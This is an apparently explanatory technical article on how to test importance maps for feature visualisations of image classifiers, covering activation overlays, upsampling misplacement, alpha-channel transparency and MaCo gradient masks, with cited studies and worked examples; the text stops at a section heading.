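# How to test methods that highlight the important parts of feature visualisations

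## What is a feature visualisation, and why mark parts of it?

A feature visualisation is an image generated by optimisation to make a chosen part of a neural network respond strongly. Researchers use these images to learn what that part detects. In a network that classifies images, one part may respond to fur, another to various kinds of balls, and another to an odd mixture of animal faces and car bodies. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced the technique as activation maximisation. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) presented a recipe for making much clearer images, which researchers still follow.

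A synthesised image usually contains more than the pattern the network responds to. Several methods therefore add an importance map, which ranks the parts of the image. The map may be a heatmap laid over the picture or a transparency mask that fades out the unimportant pixels.

Importance maps come from attribution methods, which score how much each part of a given image contributed to a given output of the network. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) describes attribution as an answer to "where" and feature visualisation as an answer to "what". Marking the important parts of a feature visualisation is an attempt to give both answers in one picture.

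### From an image to scores

An image classifier takes in a grid of pixels and outputs one score per class. In a convolutional network, the type discussed here, most layers consist of filters, which are small blocks of weights. Each filter slides across its input, and at each position the network multiplies the values under the filter by the weights and adds up the products. The resulting grid of numbers is called an activation map. In an example from Hacettepe University lecture slides, a filter 5 pixels wide, 5 pixels high and 3 colours deep combines 75 values at each position and produces a 28 × 28 activation map from a 32 × 32 colour image.

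Each filter produces one channel, whose activation map holds its value at each position. A neuron is one entry in the map. All neurons in a channel share the same weights, so they respond to the same pattern at different positions. In an example from UNC Charlotte, the first layer of a network has 290,400 neurons but only 96 filters.

Later layers apply their filters to the activation maps of earlier ones. Many of them skip positions or keep only the largest value from each small patch (max-pooling), so the maps become coarser with depth. The last layer gives the logits, which are the raw class scores. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of these powers over all classes. Here, "unit" means the part of the network that a visualisation is for, which can be a neuron, a channel, a logit, or a direction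 in activation space (a weighted combination of neurons or channels).

An entry in an activation map depends on a limited area of the input image, its receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the width of this area for a network with a single path from input to output:

r₀ = 1 + Σₗ (kₗ − 1) · s₁ · s₂ · … · sₗ₋₁

Here kₗ is the width of the filters in layer l, and sₗ is the stride, the number of positions a filter moves between stops. Two layers of filters 3 wide, the first with stride 2, give 1 + 2 + 2 × 2 = 7 pixels. The width grows quickly with depth. For three well-known classifiers, Araujo and his co-authors list 195 pixels for AlexNet, 212 for VGG-16 and 483 for ResNet-50. The last of these is wider than the 224-pixel images that ResNet-50 normally takes. Pixels near the centre of a receptive field count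 for more because they reach the entry by more paths. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the influence has a Gaussian shape and occupies only a fraction of the theoretical area.

### Activation maximisation step by step

Unlike training, which adjusts a network's weights, activation maximisation keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels of an input image. The starting image is usually random noise. Erhan and colleagues drew each pixel independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1.

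The procedure also needs an objective L(x), a number that it maximises over images x. For the neuron objective, L(x) is one entry of one activation map. The channel objective uses all entries of the map, so a response counts wherever it occurs in the image. Olah and colleagues made most of their images with the channel objective. For a class, L(x) is usually the class's logit. More recently, *SALVE* (2025) applies the method to the features of a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks activations down into simpler components, and *Probing the Probes* (2025) applies it to directions that stand for concepts such as "boat" or "cat".

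Then comes gradient ascent. The network processes the current image, and backpropagation computes, for every pixel, how much a small increase would change L. The procedure moves all pixels a little way in the direction that raises L:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε · ∂L(xₜ)/∂xₜ

where ε is the step size. It repeats this until the response stops growing or a set number of steps has passed. Erhan and colleagues ran the procedure from nine random starts and got roughly the same pattern from most of them, though their networks were small and dealt only with handwritten digits and tiny patches of natural images.

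On a modern classifier, these steps alone usually produce something that looks like noise. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) shows an image optimised for the "bell pepper" output of a network called CaffeNet. The network classifies it as a bell pepper, but no person would recognise one. L(x) does not reward a natural appearance, and there are so many possible images that many of them excite a unit without resembling anything.

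The gradient also contains patterns unrelated to the content of the image. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives the example of a 2 × 2 filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 that moves two pixels at a time across a 16 × 16 image. Each pixel is multiplied by exactly one weight, so one pixel in four receives a gradient of −1 and the others receive +1. The result is a regular checkerboard, which can build up over thousands of optimisation steps. Max-pooling has a similar effect. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) reports that the high-frequency content of the gradient jumps at each max-pooling operation between the blocks of a ResNet.

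Researchers disagree about how much of the noise is an artefact. Olah and colleagues describe the patterns as a kind of cheating, a way to activate neurons that does not occur in real life. But *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) argues that ordinary image datasets contain features that predict the class well but are fragile and do not match human notions of similarity, and that classifiers use them. If so, some of what looks like noise may reflect information that the network also uses on photographs, and an explanation that makes sense to people may leave that information out.

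Regularisation is the usual remedy. It adds a penalty R(x) that is large for images with an unnatural appearance:

x* = argmax L(x) − λR(x)

The image x* maximises the difference, and λ sets the weight of the penalty R(x). R(x) may penalise total variation (how much neighbouring pixels differ) or extreme pixel values. *SALVE* uses both. These penalties suppress noise, but also genuine edges.

Other techniques serve the same purpose without an explicit R(x). Randomly shifting, rotating and rescaling the image before each step favours patterns that survive small movements. Changing the coordinates also helps, so Olah and colleagues optimised Fourier coefficients (the strengths of the waves that add up to the image) instead of pixels. Their full procedure runs for 2,560 steps, and each step shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5 per cent, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and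 shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. The strongest constraint is a learned prior, a generative network that can only output realistic images. It gives the most lifelike results, but nobody can be sure whether a detail came from the network under study or from the generator.

These methods work better on some networks than on others. Fel and colleagues used the Fourier recipe to synthesise ten images for each of the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, with a vision transformer as the classifier. The images had far more high-frequency energy than real photographs, a problem Fel and colleagues did not see in older networks such as VGG. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) treats the difficulty as a general trade-off between activating the unit strongly and looking natural, so a natural-looking image may show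 little of what drives the unit.

Regularisation has a consequence for importance maps: a map drawn on x* can only rank what the regulariser let through.

### Why some parts of the image hardly matter

When an image is optimised for a single neuron, pixels outside the neuron's receptive field have zero gradient because they cannot affect it, and pixels near the edge of the field have little influence. If the procedure optimises pixels directly, those areas keep their starting noise except where the regulariser smooths it. If it optimises Fourier coefficients instead, each coefficient affects every pixel, so a change driven by one region leaves traces in all the others. An area can therefore look finished even though the neuron barely depends on it. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) notes the limitation that an ordinary feature visualisation cannot show which areas influence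 the neuron strongly and which do so only marginally.

The channel objective instead counts the responses at all positions, so almost every pixel lies close to the centre of some neuron's receptive field, and the image fills with copies of the pattern. A map that marked nearly all of such an image would be correct but of little use.

Visualisations of logits fall somewhere in between. Nguyen and colleagues report that an image for "bell pepper" may contain many scattered pieces of pepper instead of one whole vegetable, since adding another shiny green patch raises the score more easily than arranging a coherent object. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) compared class visualisations from several methods and found repeated patterns in some and irrelevant backgrounds in others. Their own method matches the activation statistics of real images instead of maximising a response, and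 irrelevant areas change little from the starting noise.

A part of a feature visualisation may be unnecessary even if it is clearly drawn and in the middle of the image. Olah and colleagues studied a channel whose image had eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested that it detected the tops of dogs' heads. They then optimised several images together, adding a term that made the images differ from one another. Some of these images showed fur texture without eyes. Photographs that activated the channel were broadly consistent with this, including one of a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture. A viewer who saw only the original image would probably have picked out the eyes as the important part. Fel and colleagues warn that such unimportant elements encourage confirmation bias.

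### Three claims a highlighted region can make

A bright patch on an importance map can mean any of three things about the network. The weakest claim, activity, is that the unit is active in that region. The second, effect, is that removing the region would lower the unit's response. The third, discrimination, is that the region favours the target over its rivals. The rivals are the other classes for a logit, and the other units in the same layer for a neuron or channel. Only a region that meets this third condition is discriminative, though the literature often uses the word more loosely for any part that contributes to a class score.

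The activation map records where a unit is active, but a high value at one position does not prove that the pixels directly beneath it caused the response, because the receptive field may extend far beyond them. The map is even weaker evidence of what caused the target's response when it belongs to a different unit. Görgün and colleagues give an example using a natural image and a target neuron that detects ears. In an earlier block of the network, one channel responded strongly to the ears and another to the background. They then applied layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that passes a score backwards through the network, and it assigned relevance only to the ear. By this estimate, the background had no effect on the target, even though a channel responded strongly to it. The estimate itself needs checking, though, because relevance propagation does not remove anything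 from the image.

A direct test of effect compares the image x with x′, a version in which something neutral replaces the region. The claim holds if L(x) is greater than L(x′). The size of the drop depends on the objective. If a channel image repeats a pattern many times, removing one instance may lower the total only slightly, even though that instance shows exactly the pattern the channel detects.

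Discrimination requires the rivals' scores too. If z_T is the target's logit and z_R a rival's, the region is discriminative when its removal shrinks the margin between them:

z_T(x) − z_R(x) > z_T(x′) − z_R(x′)

A region can strongly affect the target's score and still fail this test. Nguyen and colleagues note that an image synthesised for "hartebeest" is likely to excite the "impala" output strongly as well, because the two antelopes look alike. Suppose, with invented numbers, that blanking out a brown flank lowers the hartebeest logit from 20 to 15 and the impala logit from 18 to 12. The flank supports "hartebeest", but blanking it out widens the margin from 2 to 3, because the impala logit falls further. A region can also be discriminative without affecting the target's score, if it lowers a rival's.

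The choice of objective affects whether an image shows what is unique to a unit. Maximising a class's softmax probability limits the scores of other classes, while maximising its logit does not, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend using the probability for images meant to show what is unique. In the experience of Olah and colleagues, however, logits give better-looking images, perhaps because the easiest way to raise a probability is often to make the alternatives unlikely. Many of the clearest class images therefore come from an objective that does not ensure they show what distinguishes the class.

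Erhan and colleagues tested whether whole synthesised images were specific to the units they were optimised for. They fed each image back into the network, recorded how the other units responded, and found that the images were mostly specific to their own unit. This is encouraging for small networks trained on digits, but it carries over poorly to a classifier with 1,000 classes, many of them similar. The test also does not show which part of an image is specific to its unit.

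Some recent methods for natural images build a comparison between classes into the map itself. Because many attribution methods give overlapping maps for different classes, *CASE* (2025) subtracts the part of the gradient that a class shares with the classes the network most often confuses with it. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, 2026) divides the margin between two chosen ImageNet classes among visual concepts, and separates concepts whose effect both classes share from those that affect one class or pull the two apart. In both methods, the result depends on the comparison class. A region that separates a hartebeest from a lorry may not help separate it from an impala, so a test of discrimination has to specify the classes being compared.

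## How is an activation map laid over a synthesised image?

The simplest importance map for a feature visualisation is an activation overlay, which is the unit's own activation map enlarged to the size of the synthesised image and laid on top of it. Once the image exists, computing the overlay takes one more pass through the network. The overlay is direct evidence of activity, the weakest of the three claims that a highlighted region can support. People often read it as evidence of effect too, which is only safe if a position in the map corresponds to the same place in the image.

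### The procedure

For a unit in a convolutional layer, the steps are:

1. Synthesise an image x* by activation maximisation.
2. Pass x* through the network once, without the random shifts and rotations of the optimisation, which would move the pattern relative to the map.
3. Record the unit's activation map A. For a single neuron, this is the map of its whole channel. For a direction in activation space, it is the weighted sum of the channels' maps.
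4. Normalise the map to run from 0 to 1: A′ = (A − min A) / (max A − min A).
5. Upsample A′ to the size of the image, which gives a value S for every pixel.
6. Choose a threshold t and keep the pixels where S ≥ t. A smooth heatmap omits this step.
7. Combine the result with the image, either by blending a coloured version of S into x* or by greying out the pixels below the threshold.

Step 5 usually uses bilinear interpolation, which places each value of A′ at the centre of its cell and gives every pixel a weighted average of the four nearest values. If the cells are 32 pixels wide and a pixel lies dx pixels across and dy pixels down from a cell's centre, that cell's weight is (1 − |dx|/32) · (1 − |dy|/32). A pixel halfway between the centres of two neighbouring cells with values 1.0 and 0.2 therefore gets 0.6. Bicubic interpolation uses more neighbours and gives smoother curves.

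The threshold determines how large the highlighted region looks, and published tools set it in different ways. *DNNBrain* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) presents a toolbox for relating artificial networks to brains. Its documentation page *Upsampling Map* describes an overlay for natural images. The user picks images that strongly activate the unit, extracts the channel's map, interpolates it to the size of the image and applies a threshold. The example uses channel 122 in the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, an ImageNet photograph, bicubic interpolation and a threshold of 0.95.

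The example does not define the 0.95, which could mean the 95th percentile of the pixels or 95 per cent of the maximum. When bilinear interpolation enlarges a 7 × 7 map with a single active cell in the middle to 224 × 224 pixels, the top 5 per cent of pixels form a patch of about 2,500 pixels, but only about a dozen pixels exceed 95 per cent of the maximum.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, took the threshold from a whole dataset instead of a single image. They wanted to know which visual concepts the channels of a network detect, so they collected natural images with labels that mark which pixels belong to which object, part, material or colour. For each channel k they recorded the activations at every position in every image and chose the threshold Tₖ that only 0.5 per cent of these values exceeded:

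P(aₖ > Tₖ) = 0.005

Bau and colleagues upsampled each map bilinearly, kept the pixels at or above the threshold Tₖ, and compared the resulting region with the areas labelled with a concept. The score was the area shared by the region and the concept divided by the area covered by either, with both areas summed over the dataset. They counted a channel as a detector for the concept if its score exceeded 0.04. This cut-off is low, though they report that the ranking of networks remained stable with other cut-offs.

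Both kinds of threshold have problems on synthesised images. A percentile taken within one image always marks the same number of pixels, even if the unit responds equally everywhere or hardly at all. Tₖ is the same for every image and marks only activations that are unusually high for the channel, so it can leave an image unmarked. But optimisation can push a channel well beyond its usual range on photographs, and then the whole map may exceed Tₖ. It is therefore worth reporting the map's raw minimum and maximum along with the threshold.

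### A 7 × 7 map on a 224-pixel image

Many classifiers reduce a 224 × 224-pixel image to a 7 × 7 map in their last convolutional stage. Upsampling turns these 49 numbers into 50,176, one per pixel. Each cell of the map corresponds to a square of 32 × 32 pixels, about 2 per cent of the image.

The pixels that can affect a cell cover a much larger area. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* gives a formula for their position as well as their number. If the columns of the map are numbered from 0, the receptive field of column i starts at pixel

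u = −P + i · S

and ends r − 1 pixels later. Here r is the width of the receptive field, S is the combined stride of all the layers, and P is their combined padding, the border of zeros that layers add around their input. The article lists r = 212, S = 32 and P = 90 for VGG-16, and r = 483, S = 32 and P = 239 for ResNet-50. Inserting these values gives the following ranges, and the same ranges apply to rows.

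| Column of the map | Pixels under the cell | Pixels that can affect it in VGG-16 | Pixels that can affect it in ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (left edge) | 0–31 | 0–121 | 0–223 |
| 3 (middle) | 96–127 | 6–217 | 0–223 |
| 6 (right edge) | 192–223 | 102–223 | 0–223 |

In ResNet-50, every cell can depend on every pixel. In VGG-16, the middle cell can depend on about 90 per cent of the image and a corner cell on about 30 per cent.

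Suppose now that only the middle cell is active, with a normalised value of 1. Bilinear interpolation turns it into a bright spot that fades to zero over 32 pixels in each direction. At a threshold of 0.5, the overlay shows a rounded patch of about 630 pixels, little more than 1 per cent of the image. The patch correctly shows that the channel was active only at the middle position of the map, but the pixels beneath it did not necessarily cause the activity. An ear 80 pixels to the left of the centre also lies inside the VGG-16 receptive field and could be the cause. The smooth fading comes from the interpolation and does not measure how quickly the pixels lose importance. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2024), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, warn that the added resolution leads non-experts to believe that the importance of each pixel was estimated.

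The patch may also be slightly off-centre. In VGG-16, each receptive field has the same centre as its 32-pixel square. With the values listed for ResNet-50, the middle cell's receptive field is centred at pixel 98, but ordinary upsampling puts the cell's centre at 111.5. Every activation therefore lands 13.5 pixels too far to the right and too far down. Bau and colleagues avoided this error by placing each activation at the centre of its receptive field before interpolating.

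Luo and colleagues found that influence within a receptive field peaks near the centre, so a patch at the centre is a reasonable first guess. But the upsampling step doesn't check that guess. Carmichael and colleagues point out that if a layer swapped the rows and columns of its map, the map would no longer correspond to the image, yet the upsampling would proceed exactly as before. Convolutional classifiers do not normally contain such a swap, so the extent to which their maps are misaligned with the image has to be measured.

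### Where the overlay breaks down

Padding distorts the edges of the map. In the VGG-16 example, the receptive field of a corner cell is 212 pixels wide, but only 122 of those pixels lie inside the image. About two thirds of the field's area is padding, so the cell's value partly reflects the presence of a border. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), which collected activations from a million photographs, left out positions at the edges for this reason. In networks whose layers form parallel paths with different strides or padding, one cell may also combine areas of the image with different centres, so its value has no single correct position in the image.

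Vision transformers weaken the link between map and image further. A transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each patch by a vector. Its attention layers mix information between these vectors in proportions that depend on the image. One can still arrange the final vectors in a grid and upsample one component, but the value at a position may reflect content from anywhere in the image. Carmichael and colleagues list a mean receptive field of 100 per cent for each of the three transformers in their comparison. Global attention also lacks the convolutional network's heavier weighting of pixels near the centre of the receptive field.

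Logits have no activation map, because the final layers of a classifier combine all positions into one number per class, often by averaging each channel over its map. An overlay for a class visualisation must therefore come from a convolutional layer, using either a single channel or a weighted sum of several, as in Grad-CAM. The result depends on the choice of channel or weights, and a channel can be strongly active without affecting the class logit.

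Another failure is specific to synthesised images. An image made with the channel objective is full of copies of the pattern, so its map is high nearly everywhere. Normalisation then exaggerates the small variation that remains. If the activations range from 9.5 to 10.0, step 4 stretches them to the range 0 to 1, and the overlay shows vivid hot and cold areas although the channel's response differs by only 5 per cent.

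With the neuron objective, the optimiser raises the activation at one chosen position, usually the middle of the map, so the overlay would show a bright spot there whatever the neuron detects. It can still show whether the same channel also became active elsewhere in the image.

### How badly upsampling misplaces regions

The best measurements come from natural images and from classifiers whose explanations rely on upsampled maps. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare the vector at each position of their last map with a set of prototypes, which are vectors taken from patches of training photographs. This gives a similarity map for each prototype, with one score per position. To show which part of a photograph resembles the prototype, ProtoPNet upsamples the whole similarity map and crops the image to the top 5 per cent. ProtoTree sets every cell except the highest to zero before upsampling.

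Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, tested whether these crops contain the pixels responsible for the similarity score. They used photographs of 200 bird species and 196 car models. For each prototype, they ranked the pixels by the upsampled map and blackened them in that order, up to 2 per cent of the image, while recording how much of the score remained. They repeated the test with two attribution methods that trace the score back through the layers: SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and Prototype Relevance Propagation (PRP), which adapts layer-wise relevance propagation to prototype-based classifiers.

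A shorter version of the paper, *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), adds a random map as a baseline. The table gives the average share of similarity that remained for prototypes in networks built on ResNet-50. A lower value means the map highlighted more of the pixels that mattered.

| Classifier and photographs | Random | Upsampling | SmoothGrad | PRP |
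|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree, birds | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| ProtoTree, cars | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| ProtoPNet, birds (cropped) | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.31 |

For ProtoTree, the upsampled map was barely better than chance. For ProtoPNet on birds, it did nearly as well as SmoothGrad, probably because the photographs were cropped to the bird and left little background to highlight by mistake. Blackening at most 2 per cent of the pixels at random reduced ProtoPNet's similarity by between 23 and 40 per cent on average, so part of each drop in the test comes from damage to the image rather than the loss of important content.

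The misplacement can change what people conclude about a classifier. Xu-Darme and colleagues counted a crop as irrelevant if less than 5 per cent of it overlapped the bird. With upsampling, 35.4 per cent of ProtoTree's prototypes and 51.9 per cent of its patches in test photographs were irrelevant, which suggests that the classifier relies on branches and sky. With PRP, both figures fell to 0.5 per cent. For ProtoPNet with ResNet-50, the share of irrelevant prototypes fell only from 2.1 to 1.4 per cent. Overlap with the bird does not prove that a map is faithful, but for ProtoTree, PRP also did better in the blackening test.

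In the same experiments, Xu-Darme and colleagues followed PRP's ranking and extended the blackening to 10 per cent of the image. The similarity fell below a fifth of its original value before 2 per cent of the image was black for ProtoPNet with ResNet-50, and at around 7 per cent for ProtoTree. In the 7 × 7 example, 2 per cent is the area of one cell and 7 per cent that of three or four. So a small share of the pixels can account for most of a response even when every pixel has some path to it. An upsampled patch may be about the right size but in the wrong place.

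Carmichael and colleagues draw the map differently. Their algorithm computes the exact receptive field of every cell and gives the cell's score to all the pixels inside it. Where receptive fields overlap, a pixel gets the highest score. This would be useless in a network such as ResNet-50, where every cell's receptive field covers the whole image, so all pixels would get the same value. Their classifier, PixPNet, therefore uses networks cut off at an earlier layer, where receptive fields are smaller.

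To compare their mapping with upsampling, they started from a random image, restored the pixels of a bird photograph in the order given by each map, and measured how many pixels it took to recover the original similarity score. For VGG-19 cut off after its fourth pooling layer, recovery took 21.4 per cent of the pixels with their map and 99.9 per cent with the upsampled map. It took 32.0 and 55.5 per cent for VGG-16 cut off after its fifth pooling layer, and 72.8 and 97.8 per cent for ResNet-50 cut off after its third stage. Recovery took fewer pixels with their map in all ten networks they tested.

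These percentages make upsampling look worse than it is over most of the ranking, because full recovery can depend on a few pixels far from the peak, which an upsampled map ranks last. A second measure, the area under the recovery curve, covers the whole process, and on it the gap for the truncated VGG-19 was 0.94 against 0.80. Upsampling did better on one score, the share of prototypes that landed on the same annotated body part in at least 80 per cent of the photographs. For ResNet-50, Carmichael and colleagues found a share of 53.5 per cent with upsampling and 47.9 per cent with their own mapping. Shorter networks were also less accurate. The version with the smallest receptive fields, which cover 8.3 per cent of the image on average, classified 72.9 per cent of the birds correctly, compared with 81.8 per cent for the version whose receptive fields cover the whole image.

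*FAME* (Zhang and Günther, 2026) examined individual cells of 7 × 7 activation maps in ordinary classifiers and face recognition networks. It changed the pixels of a natural image in up to 500 steps, until the activations at one cell approached zero. The cell is most sensitive to the pixels that changed most. In a photograph of a bear, some cells of ResNet-101 depended on a limited part such as the head or an ear, while others also depended on the body and the surrounding background. In the shallowest face recognition network, cells matched places in the image fairly regularly, but in the deeper ones, cells in the top row of the map depended on the middle of the face.

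This is the most direct view of misalignment, but Zhang and Günther show it only for single images and give no average distance between a cell and its pixels. They did score maps for whole classes, computed for 5,000 ImageNet photographs, by removing the pixels ranked most important. A higher score means a larger loss of performance. When they removed the top 10 per cent of pixels, their method scored 0.43 and Grad-CAM, which upsamples a coarse map, scored 0.27. At 50 per cent, Grad-CAM was slightly ahead, with 2.26 against 2.17. A coarse map may therefore be good enough for marking half of an image but not for finding its most important tenth. They left transformers to future work.

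None of these studies laid a map over a synthesised image. Receptive fields are calculated the same way for any image, so a map can be misplaced on a synthesised image too. However, the measured rates do not carry over, because the pixels that influence a cell of the map depend partly on what the image contains. Visualisations of single neurons allow a rough check that photographs do not. Optimisation makes the largest changes to the pixels to which the neuron is most sensitive, so the pattern it draws should appear where those pixels are. If the pattern sits beside the map's bright patch, the overlay is misplaced.

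### Activation grids

An overlay shows one unit's activity across one synthesised image. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) instead started with a photograph and placed a separate synthesised image at every position of a layer's map.

To build such an activation grid, one passes the photograph through the network and reads off, at each position, the vector v of all the channels' activations. One then synthesises an image for that vector, treating it as a direction in activation space. In the usual objective, the optimiser maximises the dot product h · v, where h is the activation vector that the new image produces. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* found it helpful to put more weight on the angle between the vectors:

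(h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ · ‖v‖)ⁿ

A larger n penalises images that produce a strong response in a somewhat different direction. The finished images go into a grid with the same layout as the map. In a photograph of a labrador, the image at one position may show a floppy ear and the image at another may show fur. Because each image shows only the direction of its vector, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* scales the area of each cell by the vector's length, so cells with weak activity are smaller. The article's interactive diagrams also include ordinary overlays. Pointing at a channel displays a heatmap of its activations on the photograph.

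Unlike an overlay, the grid covers all the channels at a position together, and its cells remain visible as blocks, so nobody can mistake interpolated values for measurements. But it also relies on the overlay's assumption that a position in the activation map corresponds to the same place in the photograph. The image in a cell shows what the vector at that position represents, but the pixels that produced the vector may lie elsewhere, so a floppy ear in the third row of the grid does not prove that the dog's ear is in that part of the photograph. The article also acknowledges uncertainty about whether a neuron keeps the same meaning from one photograph to the next. Some neurons in GoogLeNet, the network it studied, responded to unrelated things such as cats and cars, so an image synthesised for a vector that includes such neurons may contain a car even though the photograph shows only a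 cat.

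## How else can the important part of a synthesised image be found?

An activation overlay takes its positions from a coarse grid, and enlarging the grid can put the highlighted patch in the wrong place. Other methods compute a transparency mask in the image itself. In the mask, 1 means a pixel is fully visible and 0 means it is fully transparent.

A program can optimise the mask together with the image, build the mask up from gradients while optimising the image, or fit the mask to the finished image. The results look similar, with a clear pattern fading into a plain background, but a faded area means something different for each method.

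### Optimising transparency together with the image

*Differentiable Image Parameterizations*, an article by Mordvintsev, Pezzotti and colleagues, gives the synthesised image a fourth channel. Besides its red, green and blue values, each pixel has an opacity α between 0 and 1, known as its alpha value, and gradient ascent adjusts all four. A classifier accepts only the three colour channels, so the procedure lays the semi-transparent image over a background before each pass through the network:

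o = α · x + (1 − α) · b

Here x is the colour of a pixel in the synthesised image, b is the background colour at the same place, and o is the colour the network receives. A white pixel (1.0) with an opacity of 0.25 over a black background (0.0) becomes a dark grey of 0.25. In their experiments, Mordvintsev and colleagues also corrected the blending for the way image files encode brightness.

The background determines what transparency means. Suppose a neuron responds to a bright disc surrounded by darkness, and the background is black at every step. The area around the disc can stay transparent because the background is already dark. The mask would then mark only the disc, even though the neuron's response also depends on the darkness around it. The article points out that using a fixed background is equivalent to optimising an ordinary image and then making it transparent wherever its colour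 matches the background.

Mordvintsev and colleagues therefore use a new random background at every step. In the example, the dark area would now have to be opaque black, because the background is rarely dark in the right place. An area can stay transparent only if the neuron's response stays high as the content behind it changes. They found no meaningful difference between photographs and several kinds of noise as backgrounds, provided the backgrounds varied enough, so they used smooth Gaussian noise for simplicity.

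Without a further change, the whole image would become opaque, since covering the background entirely gives the optimiser full control over what the network receives. The article prevents this by multiplying the original objective L by the average transparency:

J = L · (1 − ᾱ)

where ᾱ is the mean opacity of all pixels. To take invented numbers, an image with a mean opacity of 0.3 and an activation of 8 scores 8 × 0.7 = 5.6. An image with a mean opacity of 0.6 and an activation of 10 scores only 10 × 0.4 = 4. The more transparent image wins despite its weaker activation.

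The derivative of J shows when a pixel becomes more visible. For the opacity αᵢ of one pixel out of N, it is

∂J/∂αᵢ = (1 − ᾱ) · ∂L/∂αᵢ − L/N

The first term is the gain in activation from making the pixel more opaque, and the second is the penalty for doing so. The opacity rises as long as the gain exceeds the penalty. The more opaque the image is, the larger the gain has to be. Raising the mean opacity from 0.30 to 0.31 is worthwhile only if the activation grows by more than 1.4 per cent, while raising it from 0.60 to 0.61 requires 2.6 per cent. The same patch could therefore be visible in a sparse image and transparent in a crowded one, so opacities from different images are not directly comparable.

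The product also depends on where zero lies on the scale of L. This isn't a problem for neurons whose lowest possible activation is zero. But logits have no natural zero, because subtracting the same number from all of them leaves every class probability unchanged. If the 8 and 10 in the example were logits, subtracting 6 from each would change the scores to 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 and 4 × 0.4 = 1.6, so the more opaque image would now score higher. When L is negative, increasing the opacity raises the score. One solution is to subtract a penalty from L instead of multiplying it. For example, λ(ᾱ − 0.25)² keeps the mean opacity near 0.25, but the user has to choose both that target and λ.

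Of the three claims we can make about a highlighted region (activity, effect and discrimination), this mask comes closest to supporting effect. Random content replaces the transparent areas throughout the optimisation, and the visible part has to keep the response high without them. However, the random backgrounds may never include the content that would disturb the unit. For example, smooth noise does not contain faces, so optimising against it cannot show that a face in a transparent area would suppress the response. Mordvintsev and colleagues also tested "allied" and "adversarial" backgrounds. In the adversarial version, a second optimisation shapes the background to weaken the response, which makes the requirement for transparency much stricter.

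Intermediate opacities are harder to interpret. A value of 0.5 may mean that the unit needs only a faint version of the pattern, or that the optimisation stopped before the value converged. When L is an ordinary logit, the mask also does not show which parts distinguish the class from its rivals, because the logit does not take other classes into account.

The article demonstrates the technique with synthesised images for several layers and units, and evaluates it by how they look. It does not report how far the response falls when the opaque areas are removed. Because the opacity term changes what the optimiser draws, the mask can show which parts matter only in the image optimised with it, not in an existing feature visualisation.

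### Adding up gradients during synthesis

Fel and colleagues wanted a mask without the additional programming and computation that an alpha channel requires. They obtain one as a by-product of their synthesis method, MACO (Magnitude Constrained Optimization). Like the Fourier recipe, MACO builds the image from waves, but it treats the strength of each wave, its magnitude, separately from its phase, which determines where the crests lie. The magnitudes r stay fixed at their average over a collection of natural images, and gradient ascent changes only the phases φ:

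x = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ))

where F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which turns waves back into pixels. Fixing the magnitudes gives the image as much fine detail as an average photograph, so MACO needs no penalty for noise.

To update the phases, backpropagation first has to compute the gradient for the pixels:

∂L/∂φ = ∂L/∂x · ∂x/∂φ

The first factor on the right measures how strongly L responds to a small change in each pixel. MACO saves this factor at every step and turns the accumulated values into a mask:

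1. Start from random phases and convert them into an image.
2. Cut random crops from the image, resize them to the network's input size and add noise.
3. Compute L and its gradient for every pixel of the image.
4. Add the absolute values of this gradient to a running total.
5. Update the phases and return to step 2.
6. After the last step, rescale the total and use it as the opacity of each pixel.

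In a formula, the mask is

α ∝ Σₜ |∂L(xₜ)/∂xₜ|

where xₜ is the image at step t. The text of the paper speaks of averaging the gradients, but its pseudo-code adds up their absolute values. Xplique's *Modern Feature Visualization (MaCo)*, the documentation of a software toolbox that includes the method, also defines the transparency as a sum of absolute gradients. Whether one takes a sum or an average makes no difference after rescaling. Dropping the signs does.

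The sign of a pixel's gradient indicates whether raising or lowering the pixel's value would increase L, not whether the pixel supports the unit. If the unit responds to a border between black and white, the gradient may be positive on one side and negative on the other, even though both sides matter. This is a good reason to ignore the sign, but then fluctuations no longer cancel out. Suppose one pixel has gradients of +3, −3, +3 and −3 in four successive steps, and another has +1 each time. Their totals are 0 and 4 with signs but 12 and 4 without, so ignoring the sign makes the pixel whose gradient kept changing sign look three times as important as the one with a steady influence.

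#### The mask records the history of the image

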